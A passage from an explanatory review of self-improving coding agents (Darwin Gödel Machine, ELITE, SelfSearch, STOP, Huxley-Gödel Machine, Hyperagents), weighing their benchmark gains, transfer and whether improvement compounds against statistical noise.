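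The fixed improver also broke more agents. Only 32.5 per cent of its rewrites on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system. Over 80 rounds, that is 26 working agents instead of 41, and the best of 41 will tend to score higher than the best of 26 even if the typical agent is no better. Part of the 10 points may therefore come from rewrites breaking less often rather than from better ideas. The full system also had a larger budget, $22,000 against about $10,000 for the version with the fixed improver.

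### Transfer in the original experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by moving the finished agents, without further rewriting, to another benchmark or another language model.

| Developed on | Tested on | Starting agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
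| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

*Per cent solved, on 200 SWE-bench tasks or all 225 Polyglot exercises.*

The first row is the best evidence of transfer. The agent was developed without any Polyglot exercises, yet it solved about 33 more of them than the starting agent did. Its score was within two percentage points of the 30.7 per cent reached by an agent that the system developed on Polyglot itself, so edits made without Polyglot could produce nearly all of the gain. Likewise, an agent developed only on Python exercises did about as well in other programming languages as one developed on all six languages.

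Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. The Polyglot agent solved nine more SWE-bench tasks than the starting agent, a difference of about one standard error. The last two rows of the table show gains of about three exercises out of 225. Gains this small are equally compatible with no improvement, although Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that the improvements generalise across models.

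The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is suspiciously good. In the starting scaffold, this newer model did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the final one it solved three times as many tasks. The starting scaffold most likely limited the model, perhaps by making it copy out entire files to change a few lines. Removing that obstacle was useful, but such a large gain depends on starting with a poor scaffold.

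### Self-editing without task scores

If the main faults are this basic, a capable model might find them by reading the code. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tested this idea with ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), a system that runs no benchmark tasks while improving itself.

In each round, a language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It names seven limitations and proposes a focused remedy for each. The agent then writes seven rewrites, all starting from the same parent. Automatic checks reject a rewrite if it is empty, doesn't compile, fails to load or changes files it shouldn't.

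Next, the agent reads summaries of the surviving rewrites and picks one to three for closer study. It looks for parts that work well together, duplicate each other or make conflicting assumptions. It then writes a single new version from the parent's code, using the compatible parts. This version must also pass a short trial run, which checks, for example, that the agent matches each tool call with its result. If the new version fails, the parent stays in place for the next round.

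In one round, for example, the parent's command tool didn't report whether a command had failed, and it timed out when a command printed too much. Two rewrites each fixed one of these problems. When a test command printed 100,000 lines, the merged tool returned all of them with the correct failure code, so the value of both repairs was clear without a benchmark score.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Both Gödel machines used scores on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. All three systems started from the same agent, with either DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.7-Plus as the language model. The researchers then tested the final agents on those 60 tasks, 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 50 Polyglot exercises.

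| Model and system | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek: Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek: Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek: ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen: starting agent | 33.3 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen: Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen: Huxley-Gödel Machine | 48.3 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
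| Qwen: ELITE | 45.6 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

*Per cent solved. The final scores are averages of three runs, except those of the two rivals with Qwen, which had one run each.*

An ELITE run with DeepSeek cost about $8 and took five hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine cost $45 and took 43 hours, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine cost $30 and took 16 hours. The latter two each ran about 800 benchmark tasks during their searches. Cost is a fairer comparison than time, because the hours depend partly on how many jobs each system ran at once.

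ELITE does use some outside data, because the automatic checks run the code and the agent can't alter the results. ELITE needs these checks. Without them, the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4 per cent, slightly below the starting agent's. On the other two benchmarks it was 51.3 and 45.3 per cent, far below the starting agent's 64. ELITE has no archive to fall back on, so if one version is broken, all later versions descend from it. Checking only that the code runs is a weak test, but it catches the most damaging mistakes.

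### Which differences exceed the noise

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE's gain of 25.6 points with DeepSeek is more than three standard errors and clearly real. The three final scores differ by only one or two tasks out of 60, which is too little to establish a real difference. The comparison also favors the other methods, because they used these tasks to choose their agents and so their scores include some luck, while all 60 tasks were held out for ELITE.

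The transfer results are less certain. On 50 tasks from each benchmark, ELITE gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, or fewer than five tasks, and 5.3 points on Polyglot, or fewer than three. Even if two agents agree on four tasks in five, the difference between their scores on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so the first gain is suggestive and the second is well within the noise. Over all 100 tasks, the gain is about 7 points, with a standard error of more than 4.

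With DeepSeek, ELITE's lead over its rivals is better supported. Each of its three runs beat all six rival runs on both benchmarks. If the systems were equally good, this would happen on a given benchmark about once in 84 times. The lead is therefore probably real for these tasks, though a different 50 tasks might have given a different result. With Qwen, ELITE led the Huxley-Gödel Machine by between one and two tasks on each transfer benchmark, which is too small a lead to be evidence of a difference.

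Ren and colleagues also tried three, five and nine rewrites per round, and seven did best on both transfer benchmarks. If they chose seven after seeing those scores, the comparison slightly favours ELITE.

The starting agent's scores are another reason for doubt, because each appears to come from a single test. Fu and colleagues found that an unchanged agent's score can vary by 13 points over repeated runs on 60 tasks. In one ELITE run that the researchers examined closely, the starting agent scored 60 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, and six of the seven separate rewrites in the first successful round scored between 77 and 83 per cent. Different edits rarely produce such similar gains. Several of them may have repaired the same fault, or the starting agent may have scored low by chance.

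The remaining rewrite from that round solved only 2 of the 60 tasks. The merged version scored 81.7 per cent, and eight more rounds raised the agent's score only to 86.7 per cent. Four-fifths of the gain came from the first accepted update. Two of the later updates lowered the score, but ELITE accepted them because it could not detect the drop.

### Why the transfer results disagree

In the original experiments, an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine doubled the starting score on a benchmark it had never seen, but the same system produced no measurable transfer in Ren and colleagues' experiments with DeepSeek.

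ELITE's results suggest that fitting to the benchmark can explain only part of the pattern. The search may have favoured edits that suited the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks and were useless elsewhere. But ELITE received no scores from SWE-bench Pro, and its gain there was also three and a half times its average gain on the other two benchmarks. Something about the SWE-bench Pro tasks must have made them more responsive to scaffold edits. For instance, they may involve larger files and longer outputs, which a crude editing tool handles badly. Fitting might explain the difference in transfer between ELITE and the other methods, which is about 6 to 8 points of the gap.

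The choice of language model probably matters as well, because a better editing tool does little for a model that can already solve simple exercises. The large gain on Polyglot in the original experiments came with o3-mini, which started at 14 per cent. With Claude, which started above 30 per cent, an agent developed on Polyglot gained only about one point on the same exercises. DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 64 per cent.

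The searches also differed in length and in the models they used. The original system ran for 80 rounds, with o1 making the diagnoses. Ren and colleagues stopped their version after roughly 800 benchmark tasks, or only about 25 rewrites at the reported speed, whereas a single run of ELITE produced 48 separate rewrites and 7 merged versions. Ren and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to produce the rewrites and to solve the tasks. A longer search with a stronger model for diagnosis might have found more edits of general use.

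Other systems give mixed results too. Of the two agents that Liu and colleagues moved from Polyglot to SWE-bench Pro, only one beat the starting agent. *Evo²* (2026), which changes a model's weights as well as its scaffold, reports useful transfer among three coding benchmarks. A self-edited agent may improve on other tasks, but each agent needs to be tested to find out.

### What selecting by score added

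Ren and colleagues also ran versions of ELITE that kept one of the seven rewrites instead of merging them. In one version, the system tested all seven on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the highest scorer. In another, a language model read the code and chose one. A third combined a model's pairwise judgments the way SIFT does.

| How the next version is made | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
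|---|---|---|---|
| Merge compatible parts (ELITE) | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| Keep the highest scorer | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| Keep the one a model chooses | 83.3 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Keep the winner of pairwise judgments | 85.0 | 72.0 | 46.0 |

*Per cent solved, with DeepSeek. ELITE's scores are averages of three runs, and each of the others had one run.*

Selecting by score gave the highest result on SWE-bench Pro but transferred less than ELITE. This looks like fitting to the benchmark, though transfer was also lower than ELITE's when a model chose without seeing any scores (third row). Selecting by score solved five more tasks than that version on SWE-bench Pro, one more on SWE-bench Verified and one fewer on Polyglot.

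The scores raised the result on the benchmark that supplied them and made no visible difference, for better or worse, on the others. If ELITE's lead on those other benchmarks is real, it may come from merging several improvements instead of choosing one. These are single runs on small sets of tasks, so repeating them would be more useful than testing another version.

The drop to 46 per cent on Polyglot in the last row is the largest difference between the versions. That agent solved nine fewer exercises than the one it started from, though it did well on the other two benchmarks. Running a few Polyglot exercises during the search would probably have revealed the drop. Working without task scores can keep a program from fitting to a benchmark, but it can also let the loss of an ability go undetected.

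The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) states that such experiments must show that a change the agent kept caused the better results, not repeated exposure to the evaluator. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to meet this standard during the search itself. Their system compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, derives rules for when the agent should check its work, and replays those rules on other tasks before keeping them. They report gains on several benchmarks from only 300 logs, none from the test tasks.

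### Learning from its own editing sessions

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) gives the agent its source code and detailed records of earlier sessions in which it edited itself, but still no task scores. The records include its reasoning, every tool call with the result, and the changes it made. If the agent had trouble reading a long file while editing itself, it may well have the same trouble when it works on someone else's program.

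The researchers ran two lines of agents side by side for ten rounds. They asked one line to build abilities it lacked, and the other to get better at changing its approach when something went wrong. Each line could read the other's latest record. A stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek V4 Pro) did the editing, and a cheaper one from the same family then solved the test tasks.

In the fifth round with DeepSeek, one agent shortened its search results by keeping only the beginning and end of long lines, which sometimes cut out the matching text. An agent in the other lineage found the fault in the session record and changed the tool to show the text around each match. The first lineage then reproduced the fault and adopted the repair. The agents had seen a tool fail and corrected it, much as the delivery program did, although no benchmark was involved.

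Yang and colleagues tested the four final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual and all 89 from TerminalBench. The published scores and counts of shared successes let readers calculate how many tasks each agent newly solved and how many it no longer solved.

| Final agent | Starting agent solved | Final agent solved | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
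| GPT, new abilities | 161 | 178 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT, changing approach | 161 | 165 | 18 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, new abilities | 197 | 209 | 25 | 13 |
| DeepSeek, changing approach | 197 | 212 | 26 | 11 |

*Totals over 269 tasks from three benchmarks.*

If a rewrite made no difference, chance would produce a split as uneven as 28 to 11 about 1 per cent of the time, 26 to 11 about 2 per cent, and 25 to 13 about 7 per cent. A split of 18 to 14 would be common. The gains are therefore probably real but modest, between 1 and 6 points overall. The two agents in each family are compared with the same single test of the starting agent, so if the starting agent happened to score low, both look better than they should.

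Every agent lost some tasks as well as gaining others, though some of those losses are due to chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in all sixteen self-edited agents they studied in *Beneath the Surface*. One agent became 5.2 points more reliable but could no longer solve ten tasks that the original could. The new version is worse for someone who depends on one of those ten, and an average score doesn't show this. When they moved the agents to new benchmarks, the range of general tasks the agents could solve usually shrank, and the range of coding tasks grew for only one of the two kinds of scaffold.

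SelfSearch did about as well as two searches that used scores, and it cost less. Those two searches tested each new agent on only ten tasks, though, so they had very little information for choosing between agents. The comparison shows that scores from ten tasks add little, but a search that used several hundred tasks might have done better.

In a separate test on TerminalBench, an agent that cost $4.03 to develop solved 73 of the 89 tasks, as many as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, when both ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each solved seven tasks that the other didn't.

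### Whether training supplied the missing data

ELITE and SelfSearch improved without task scores, so the information about which edits would help must have come from somewhere else. It most likely came from the language models' training text, which includes a great deal of code shaped by decades of programmers finding out through trial and error which tools work. If so, the models drew on outside data that other people had already collected.

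The edits fit this explanation. The Darwin Gödel Machine, SelfSearch and the agent built by Robeyns and colleagues all added ways to change part of a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SelfSearch's tools resemble designs already shown to work in coding agents. With DeepSeek, both lines added a search tool, partial viewing and exact replacement in the first round. Ren and colleagues likewise attribute the discovery of the faults that ELITE repaired to the model's programming knowledge.

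The starting agents made improvements easy to find. For example, the description of the editing tool in the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent included a note that the tool didn't support partial viewing or partial edits. A model with prior knowledge of good editing tools could identify what to add from that note, with little need for a benchmark.

As a harder test, Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE on a better starting agent, the established scaffold mini-swe-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5. The score rose from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, from 70 to 78 on SWE-bench Verified and from 72 to 78 on Polyglot, which are gains of seven, four and three tasks in a single run. These results suggest that ELITE can do more than repair a deliberately crude agent, though the model may simply have known further improvements that the designers had left out.

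SelfSearch's session records could be a second source of information. When Yang and colleagues withheld the records, the average score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. On 120 tasks, these differences are too small to establish that the records helped.

There is better evidence that the agents used what they had built. They viewed selected lines of a file on more than a third of the test tasks and replaced exact pieces of text on about three-quarters. However, GPT's agents spent several rounds refining a tool for reading their own session records and never used it on a test task. Without scores, an agent can keep refining a tool that helps only with editing itself.

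People also supplied some of the guidance. Yang and colleagues adjusted SelfSearch's instructions after reading the code from trial runs, though they didn't test those trial agents on benchmarks. The DeepSeek version was told to make changes that would help in ordinary tasks and warned against too much extra planning. A program would otherwise have to learn this from its results.

None of these experiments separates what the model already knew from what it found out. One way to do so would be to give an agent unfamiliar tools for which the usual good practice does harm. For example, exact replacement might be slow and unreliable, while rewriting a whole file is quick. An agent that relied on its training would add the familiar tool and do worse, and only results from actual tasks would show the mistake. Similarly, a model could guess from the delivery program's code that separate speeds for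 each day would help, but it would still need the scanner records to fill in the table.

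## Whether a better program becomes better at improving itself

The agents in these experiments got better at solving tasks. Their gains would compound only if each improvement also made the next one bigger. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a program's score, and each later round adds 0.7 times as much as the round before it. The second round adds 7 points, the third adds 4.9, and n rounds add a total of

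10 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)/(1 − 0.7)

This total approaches 33 points, however long the program runs. At a ratio of 1, every round adds 10 points. At 1.2, growth accelerates, and a program that started from zero on a 100-point test would run out of tasks in the seventh round. On a test with no upper limit, the money or time needed for each round would eventually limit the program's growth.

The ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's depends on how much better the improver has become and how much harder the remaining faults are to fix. If the improver becomes 20 per cent more effective every round, but the remaining faults yield 40 per cent less, the ratio is 1.2 × 0.6, or 0.72. The gains then shrink toward zero even though the improver keeps getting better. So showing that a better program is also a better improver isn't enough to show that its gains will compound.

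### Measuring the ratio

Estimating the ratio of one round's gain to the previous round's requires the scores of three successive versions, and noise in all three affects the result. Suppose the true gains are 10 and 7 points, and each version attempts a separate set of 200 tasks and solves about half. The estimated ratio then has a standard error of about 0.7, so a true ratio of 0.7 could easily come out as 0 or 1.4. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 11,000 tasks per version. Using the same tasks for every version would also reduce the error, as would averaging over many rounds. Each round must use the same amount of resources, since a program that uses twice as much in its second round may gain more for that reason alone.

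Benchmark points are a poor measure of whether a program is getting better at improving itself, especially near the top of the scale. A program that starts at zero and halves its failures every round scores 50, then 75, then 87.5 per cent. Each gain in points is half the previous one, a ratio of 0.5, so progress seems to be dying out even though the program removes the same share of its failures each time. Faulty tests also lower the highest score it can reach. A better measure would be the work needed to repair a fixed set of faults, as in the test with fifty broken programs proposed for the delivery program.

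Even with a perfect unit for measuring gains, one couldn't tell whether a change in them came from the improver or from the program it was improving. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give an example in which any improver would gain 0.1 from program A and 0.8 from program B. If a run applies an early improver to A and a later one to B, its gains grow eightfold even though the two improvers are equally good. They prove that if each state of the program always comes with the same improver, no number of such runs can distinguish the two explanations.

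In a swap test, researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting program and the same budget, then compare the resulting programs on held-out tasks. To show compounding, they would have to repeat the test over several rounds and find that the improver's gains were growing. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment compared the full system with a version whose improver stayed fixed, but this was not a swap test because the two runs soon had different agents to improve.

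Swap tests are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, most of them from September and October 2026. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only 4 started both improvers from the same point with a matched budget. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of a released system, and the updated improver added 7.2 to another copy. This is the right kind of evidence for a better improver, but it covers only one step, so it can't show whether the next update would help as much.

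### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Another of the four dates from 2023. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called the seed improver. It takes a scoring function u, a program s and a language model L, asks the model for several better versions of s, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can work on its own code, provided that something can score improvers. STOP scores an improver I by how good it makes other programs:

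û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks

Each round replaces the improver with the best version of itself that it can produce:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

For example, the tasks might be to improve the delivery program and a program that plans van routes. An improver that made both more accurate would score well, and it would replace itself with a version that made them even more accurate.

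The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives ten-digit strings of zeros and ones, each with a label that depends on whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. Over one to three rounds of self-improvement, the average score on fresh puzzles rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3 per cent.

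GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed a strategy, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the improver's longer code. It also wrote improvers that accidentally returned their input unchanged. When most other rewrites did harm, these improvers scored best, and progress stopped. GPT-3.5 had started ahead, with 65 per cent against GPT-4's 61, so the starting score was a poor guide to which model would improve. GPT-4 started lower mainly because it wrote more ambitious solutions that ran out of time.

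Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced in four rounds and tried it on five new tasks, without further changes.

| Task | Initial program | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| Satisfying a logical formula | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Dividing a network in two | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
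| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

*Scores in per cent.*

This is good evidence that the improver had become better at improving programs in general, since both improvers started from the same initial programs. It is less certain that it also became better at improving itself, and the researchers warn that an improver can gain one ability without the other. GPT-4's rewrites often added established search methods, such as keeping the best few candidates and building on each. An improver can gain a lot by adopting such a method, but it can adopt each one only once.

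STOP was a small demonstration that used models that are now old and tasks that a computer could score quickly. It also kept only one improver at a time, whereas later systems keep an archive and must choose which stored agents to build on.

### Choosing agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that agents that code better are also better at editing themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption and found that an agent's score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be.

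Their alternative uses the descendants' own results. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, and the researchers define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of the agent that the system would finally select from its clade. Nobody can know this while the search is still running, so the system estimates it by pooling every test so far:

estimate = tests passed by the clade / tests attempted by the clade

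Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 tests, and each of its two children passed 12 of 30. The estimate for A's clade is 54/120, or 45 per cent. Agent B passed 24 of 60, but each of its two children passed 18 of 30, so the estimate for B's clade is 60/120, or 50 per cent. A system that compared the agents' own scores would favour A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

For each clade, the system draws a random success rate that is plausible given the test results, then builds on the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes gets the highest draw even when its estimate isn't the highest. The draws vary less as the budget runs out, so the search explores less and relies more on what it has found.

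The system also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop testing an unpromising agent early. It writes a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents, or about 15 tests per agent on average.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. These assumptions remove much of what makes the original machine impractical. The real system also has only an estimate of clade metaproductivity.

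### How poorly scores predict descendants

To compare the predictors, Wang and colleagues took the score of each agent's best descendant in completed searches. They then calculated the correlation between those scores and the measure each system uses to choose parents, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| System and its guide | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues: agent's own result | 0.44 | 0.27 |
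| Darwin Gödel Machine: agent's own result | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: clade's pooled results | 0.78 | 0.63 |

*Correlations, with more weight on predictions that used more tests.*

The pooled results had an advantage because they included other descendants of the same agent. The researchers left out the branch with the best descendant so that the predictor would not include the result it was meant to predict. Without the weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlation fell to 0.51 on SWE-bench, not far above the 0.44 for Robeyns and colleagues' system, but rose to 0.87 on Polyglot.

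The low correlations are weaker evidence against a link between coding and self-editing than they appear, because they could occur even if every gain in coding ability made an agent better at editing itself. Noisy test scores would lower the correlations. The way the researchers measured descendants also lowers them. Every other agent in a search descends from the starting agent, so the starting agent gets credit for the best result of the whole search, although its own score is usually among the lowest. Other early agents also tend to have low scores and many descendants.

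The clade's results help in deciding where to search next, but they don't show how good the ancestor was at improving itself. A clade can do well because its ancestor wrote good rewrites, or because the ancestor was already a good agent that needed little further work. A swap test would be needed to tell these apart. For a new agent with no descendants, the clade estimate is the agent's own score.

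The researchers also compared the three systems with a limit of 800 tests each. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 did the rewriting and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of Qwen3-Coder did the rewriting and a small version solved the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
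| Robeyns and colleagues | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

*Scores in per cent, on about 60 tasks from each benchmark.*

The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by about two tasks on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving in processor time was much larger, by a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. Part of that saving comes from starting a new job as soon as a processor is free, which any of these systems could do. Language model fees may not have fallen by as much.

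### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent changes itself according to instructions from a fixed procedure that people wrote for coding tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a "meta agent", or improver, which rewrites both. The improver can read the archive and earlier results, and it is given the number of rounds remaining. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

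The researchers used four kinds of task:

- programming exercises from Polyglot
- predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper
- writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot
- grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems

On Polyglot, 80 rounds raised the score on the full benchmark from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result. Another set of runs combined paper review and robot rewards for 100 rounds. The results from here on are medians of five runs. Accuracy on unseen papers reached 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a reviewing agent designed by people. On a new robot task that rewarded raising the body as high as possible, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. With a fixed improver, the scores were 0 on paper review and 0.21 on the robot task.

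The hyperagents did not score significantly higher than a better fixed improver. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions to the two tasks by hand, it scored 0.59 and 0.35. The editable improver's clearest benefit was that it made this manual work unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues reserved mathematics grading to test whether the improver had learned anything general. They gave an improver k rounds to work on a task agent, then chose the best new agent using separate validation problems. Their measure, improvement@k or imp@k, is that agent's test score minus the starting agent's. The improver can't edit itself during these rounds, so imp@k reflects the ability it already has. They used 50 rounds, and transferred the task agent, the improver, or both from hyperagents trained on papers and robots to the grading task.

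| Parts moved to mathematics grading | Gain in 50 rounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0 to 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The first and third rows amount to a swap test, since the original and the learned improver started from the same task agent and had the same number of rounds. The learned improver did far better in a kind of task it had never worked on. It had acquired methods that could help with almost any task that has a score, such as recording the scores of earlier versions and keeping notes on what had gone wrong. In one note from the paper-review runs, it recorded that a change had overcorrected, making the agent accept 94 per cent of papers, and planned stricter criteria for rejection.

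The size of the gain is misleading, however, because the initial task agent scored zero only for failing to give its answers in the required format. The underlying model may already have been able to grade quite well, so an improver that fixed the format would immediately gain most of what the model could do, while one that missed the problem would gain nothing. The wide interval in the second row fits this explanation, because its upper end shows that at least one run with the original improver also gained 0.56. The experiment therefore shows that the learned improver was better at getting a broken agent to work, but gives much less evidence about whether it could improve an agent that already worked.

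The researchers also let the hyperagents continue editing both parts for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. Those that began with earlier experience, and so with a better improver, progressed faster at first, but their final score of 0.64 was not significantly higher than the 0.61 reached by those that began from scratch. Zhang and colleagues note that gains become harder at higher scores, which is the ceiling problem again. They say the result supports the possibility of compounding, but that their experiments don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

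### Whether the gains are repairs of a weak start

One objection to all these results is that the starting agents were so crude that almost any competent edit would help. If so, the gains come from a limited number of basic repairs, and the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's will soon fall well below 1. A stronger starting agent should then gain much less.

| Run | Start | End | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
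|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues, SWE-bench | 17.0 | 53.0 | 36.0 | 43% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 38% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 20.3 | 30.5 | 10.2 | 13% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 60 SWE-bench tasks | 40.0 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 28% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, all 500 SWE-bench tasks | 53.2 | 61.4 | 8.2 | 18% |
| Hyperagents, mathematics grading | 56.1 | 60.1 | 4.0 | 9% |

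*Scores in per cent, including tasks that guided the search. SWE-bench here means SWE-bench Verified.*

Programs that started stronger generally improved less, though the pattern is uneven and the runs used different models and tasks. A weak start also doesn't guarantee a large gain, as the Polyglot run shows. Even an elaborate agent can have a basic fault. Robeyns and colleagues deliberately started with an agent they considered sophisticated, but it could edit files only by rewriting them whole.

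The run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks is the best evidence that the gains continue beyond basic repairs. It used 8,000 tests, and the final agent solved 41 more tasks than an already capable starting agent. That is too many to be chance alone, although selecting the agent on the same tasks probably inflated the number. Wang and colleagues then tried the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, leaving out the tasks that appear in both. It solved 40.1 per cent of the remaining 207, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent. That gain of 11 tasks is encouraging but could still be luck.

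The last row of the table comes from a hyperagent that began with ProofAutoGrader, a grading program designed by people, and a learned improver. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose by 4 points. The average grading error hardly changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175, so the new grader made fewer but larger errors. The researchers didn't report a matching run with the original improver, which would have shown whether the learned one was responsible. The gains were also small in the ELITE experiment that started from mini-swe-agent, at only a few tasks on each benchmark.

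Comparison with human designs gives the objection some further support. On the 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the human-designed SWE-agent solved 39.6 per cent with the same model, one task fewer than the self-edited agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine also performed about as well as the best human-designed agent. If self-editing mainly recovers designs that programmers already know, gains should slow around that level. Possible exceptions are the hyperagents' lead over the human-designed paper reviewer and the score of 61.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which beat the best human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the benchmark's leaderboard.

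An experiment with AIDE², a system that improves an agent for AI research, addresses the objection more directly. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that AIDE² found seven successive improvements in eight days, and that they carried over to four held-out benchmarks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an "ignition test" of whether the improved agent was also a better improver. The test compared two improvers, the agent from round 47 and the original human-designed agent. Both started by improving the same round-47 agent, so neither began with a crude program, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

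The result was inconclusive. The improved agent was not obviously worse as an improver, but three runs per arm were too few to detect a modest advantage. If final scores varied between runs by 2.3 points, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, three runs per arm could reliably detect only a difference of more than 5 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 21 runs per arm, or 42 in total. Those runs would cost over $900,000 if each cost $22,000, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run did, or about $1,300 if each cost the $30 that Ren and colleagues spent on a search with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and a cheaper model.

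## Rewriting the trained model: training code, compute and cost

Most of the agents so far edited only their scaffolds, which does not change the language model's knowledge or reasoning ability. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, swapping one Qwen model for another changed the starting score on SWE-bench Verified by 35 points, while rewriting the scaffold added at most 10. Once a scaffold uses most of the model's ability, further gains have to come mainly from different weights.

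### Editing what the training run reads

Nobody can tell which weights to correct, so an agent has to edit the code and data that produce them. During training, the model predicts a piece of text, and the training code measures how far off the prediction was, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run repeats these steps a huge number of times. AI companies usually train in two stages, first on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then on a smaller set of worked examples and graded tasks (post-training).

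The agent can choose the training examples, their proportions, the size of each weight update, the measure of error and when training stops. Sage-Evolve-Preview's agent, for example, rewrote training examples to stop a model from giving overlong answers. Such an edit is ordinary text and may take minutes to write, but reading it is seldom enough to tell whether it will help, so someone has to pay for a training run to find out.

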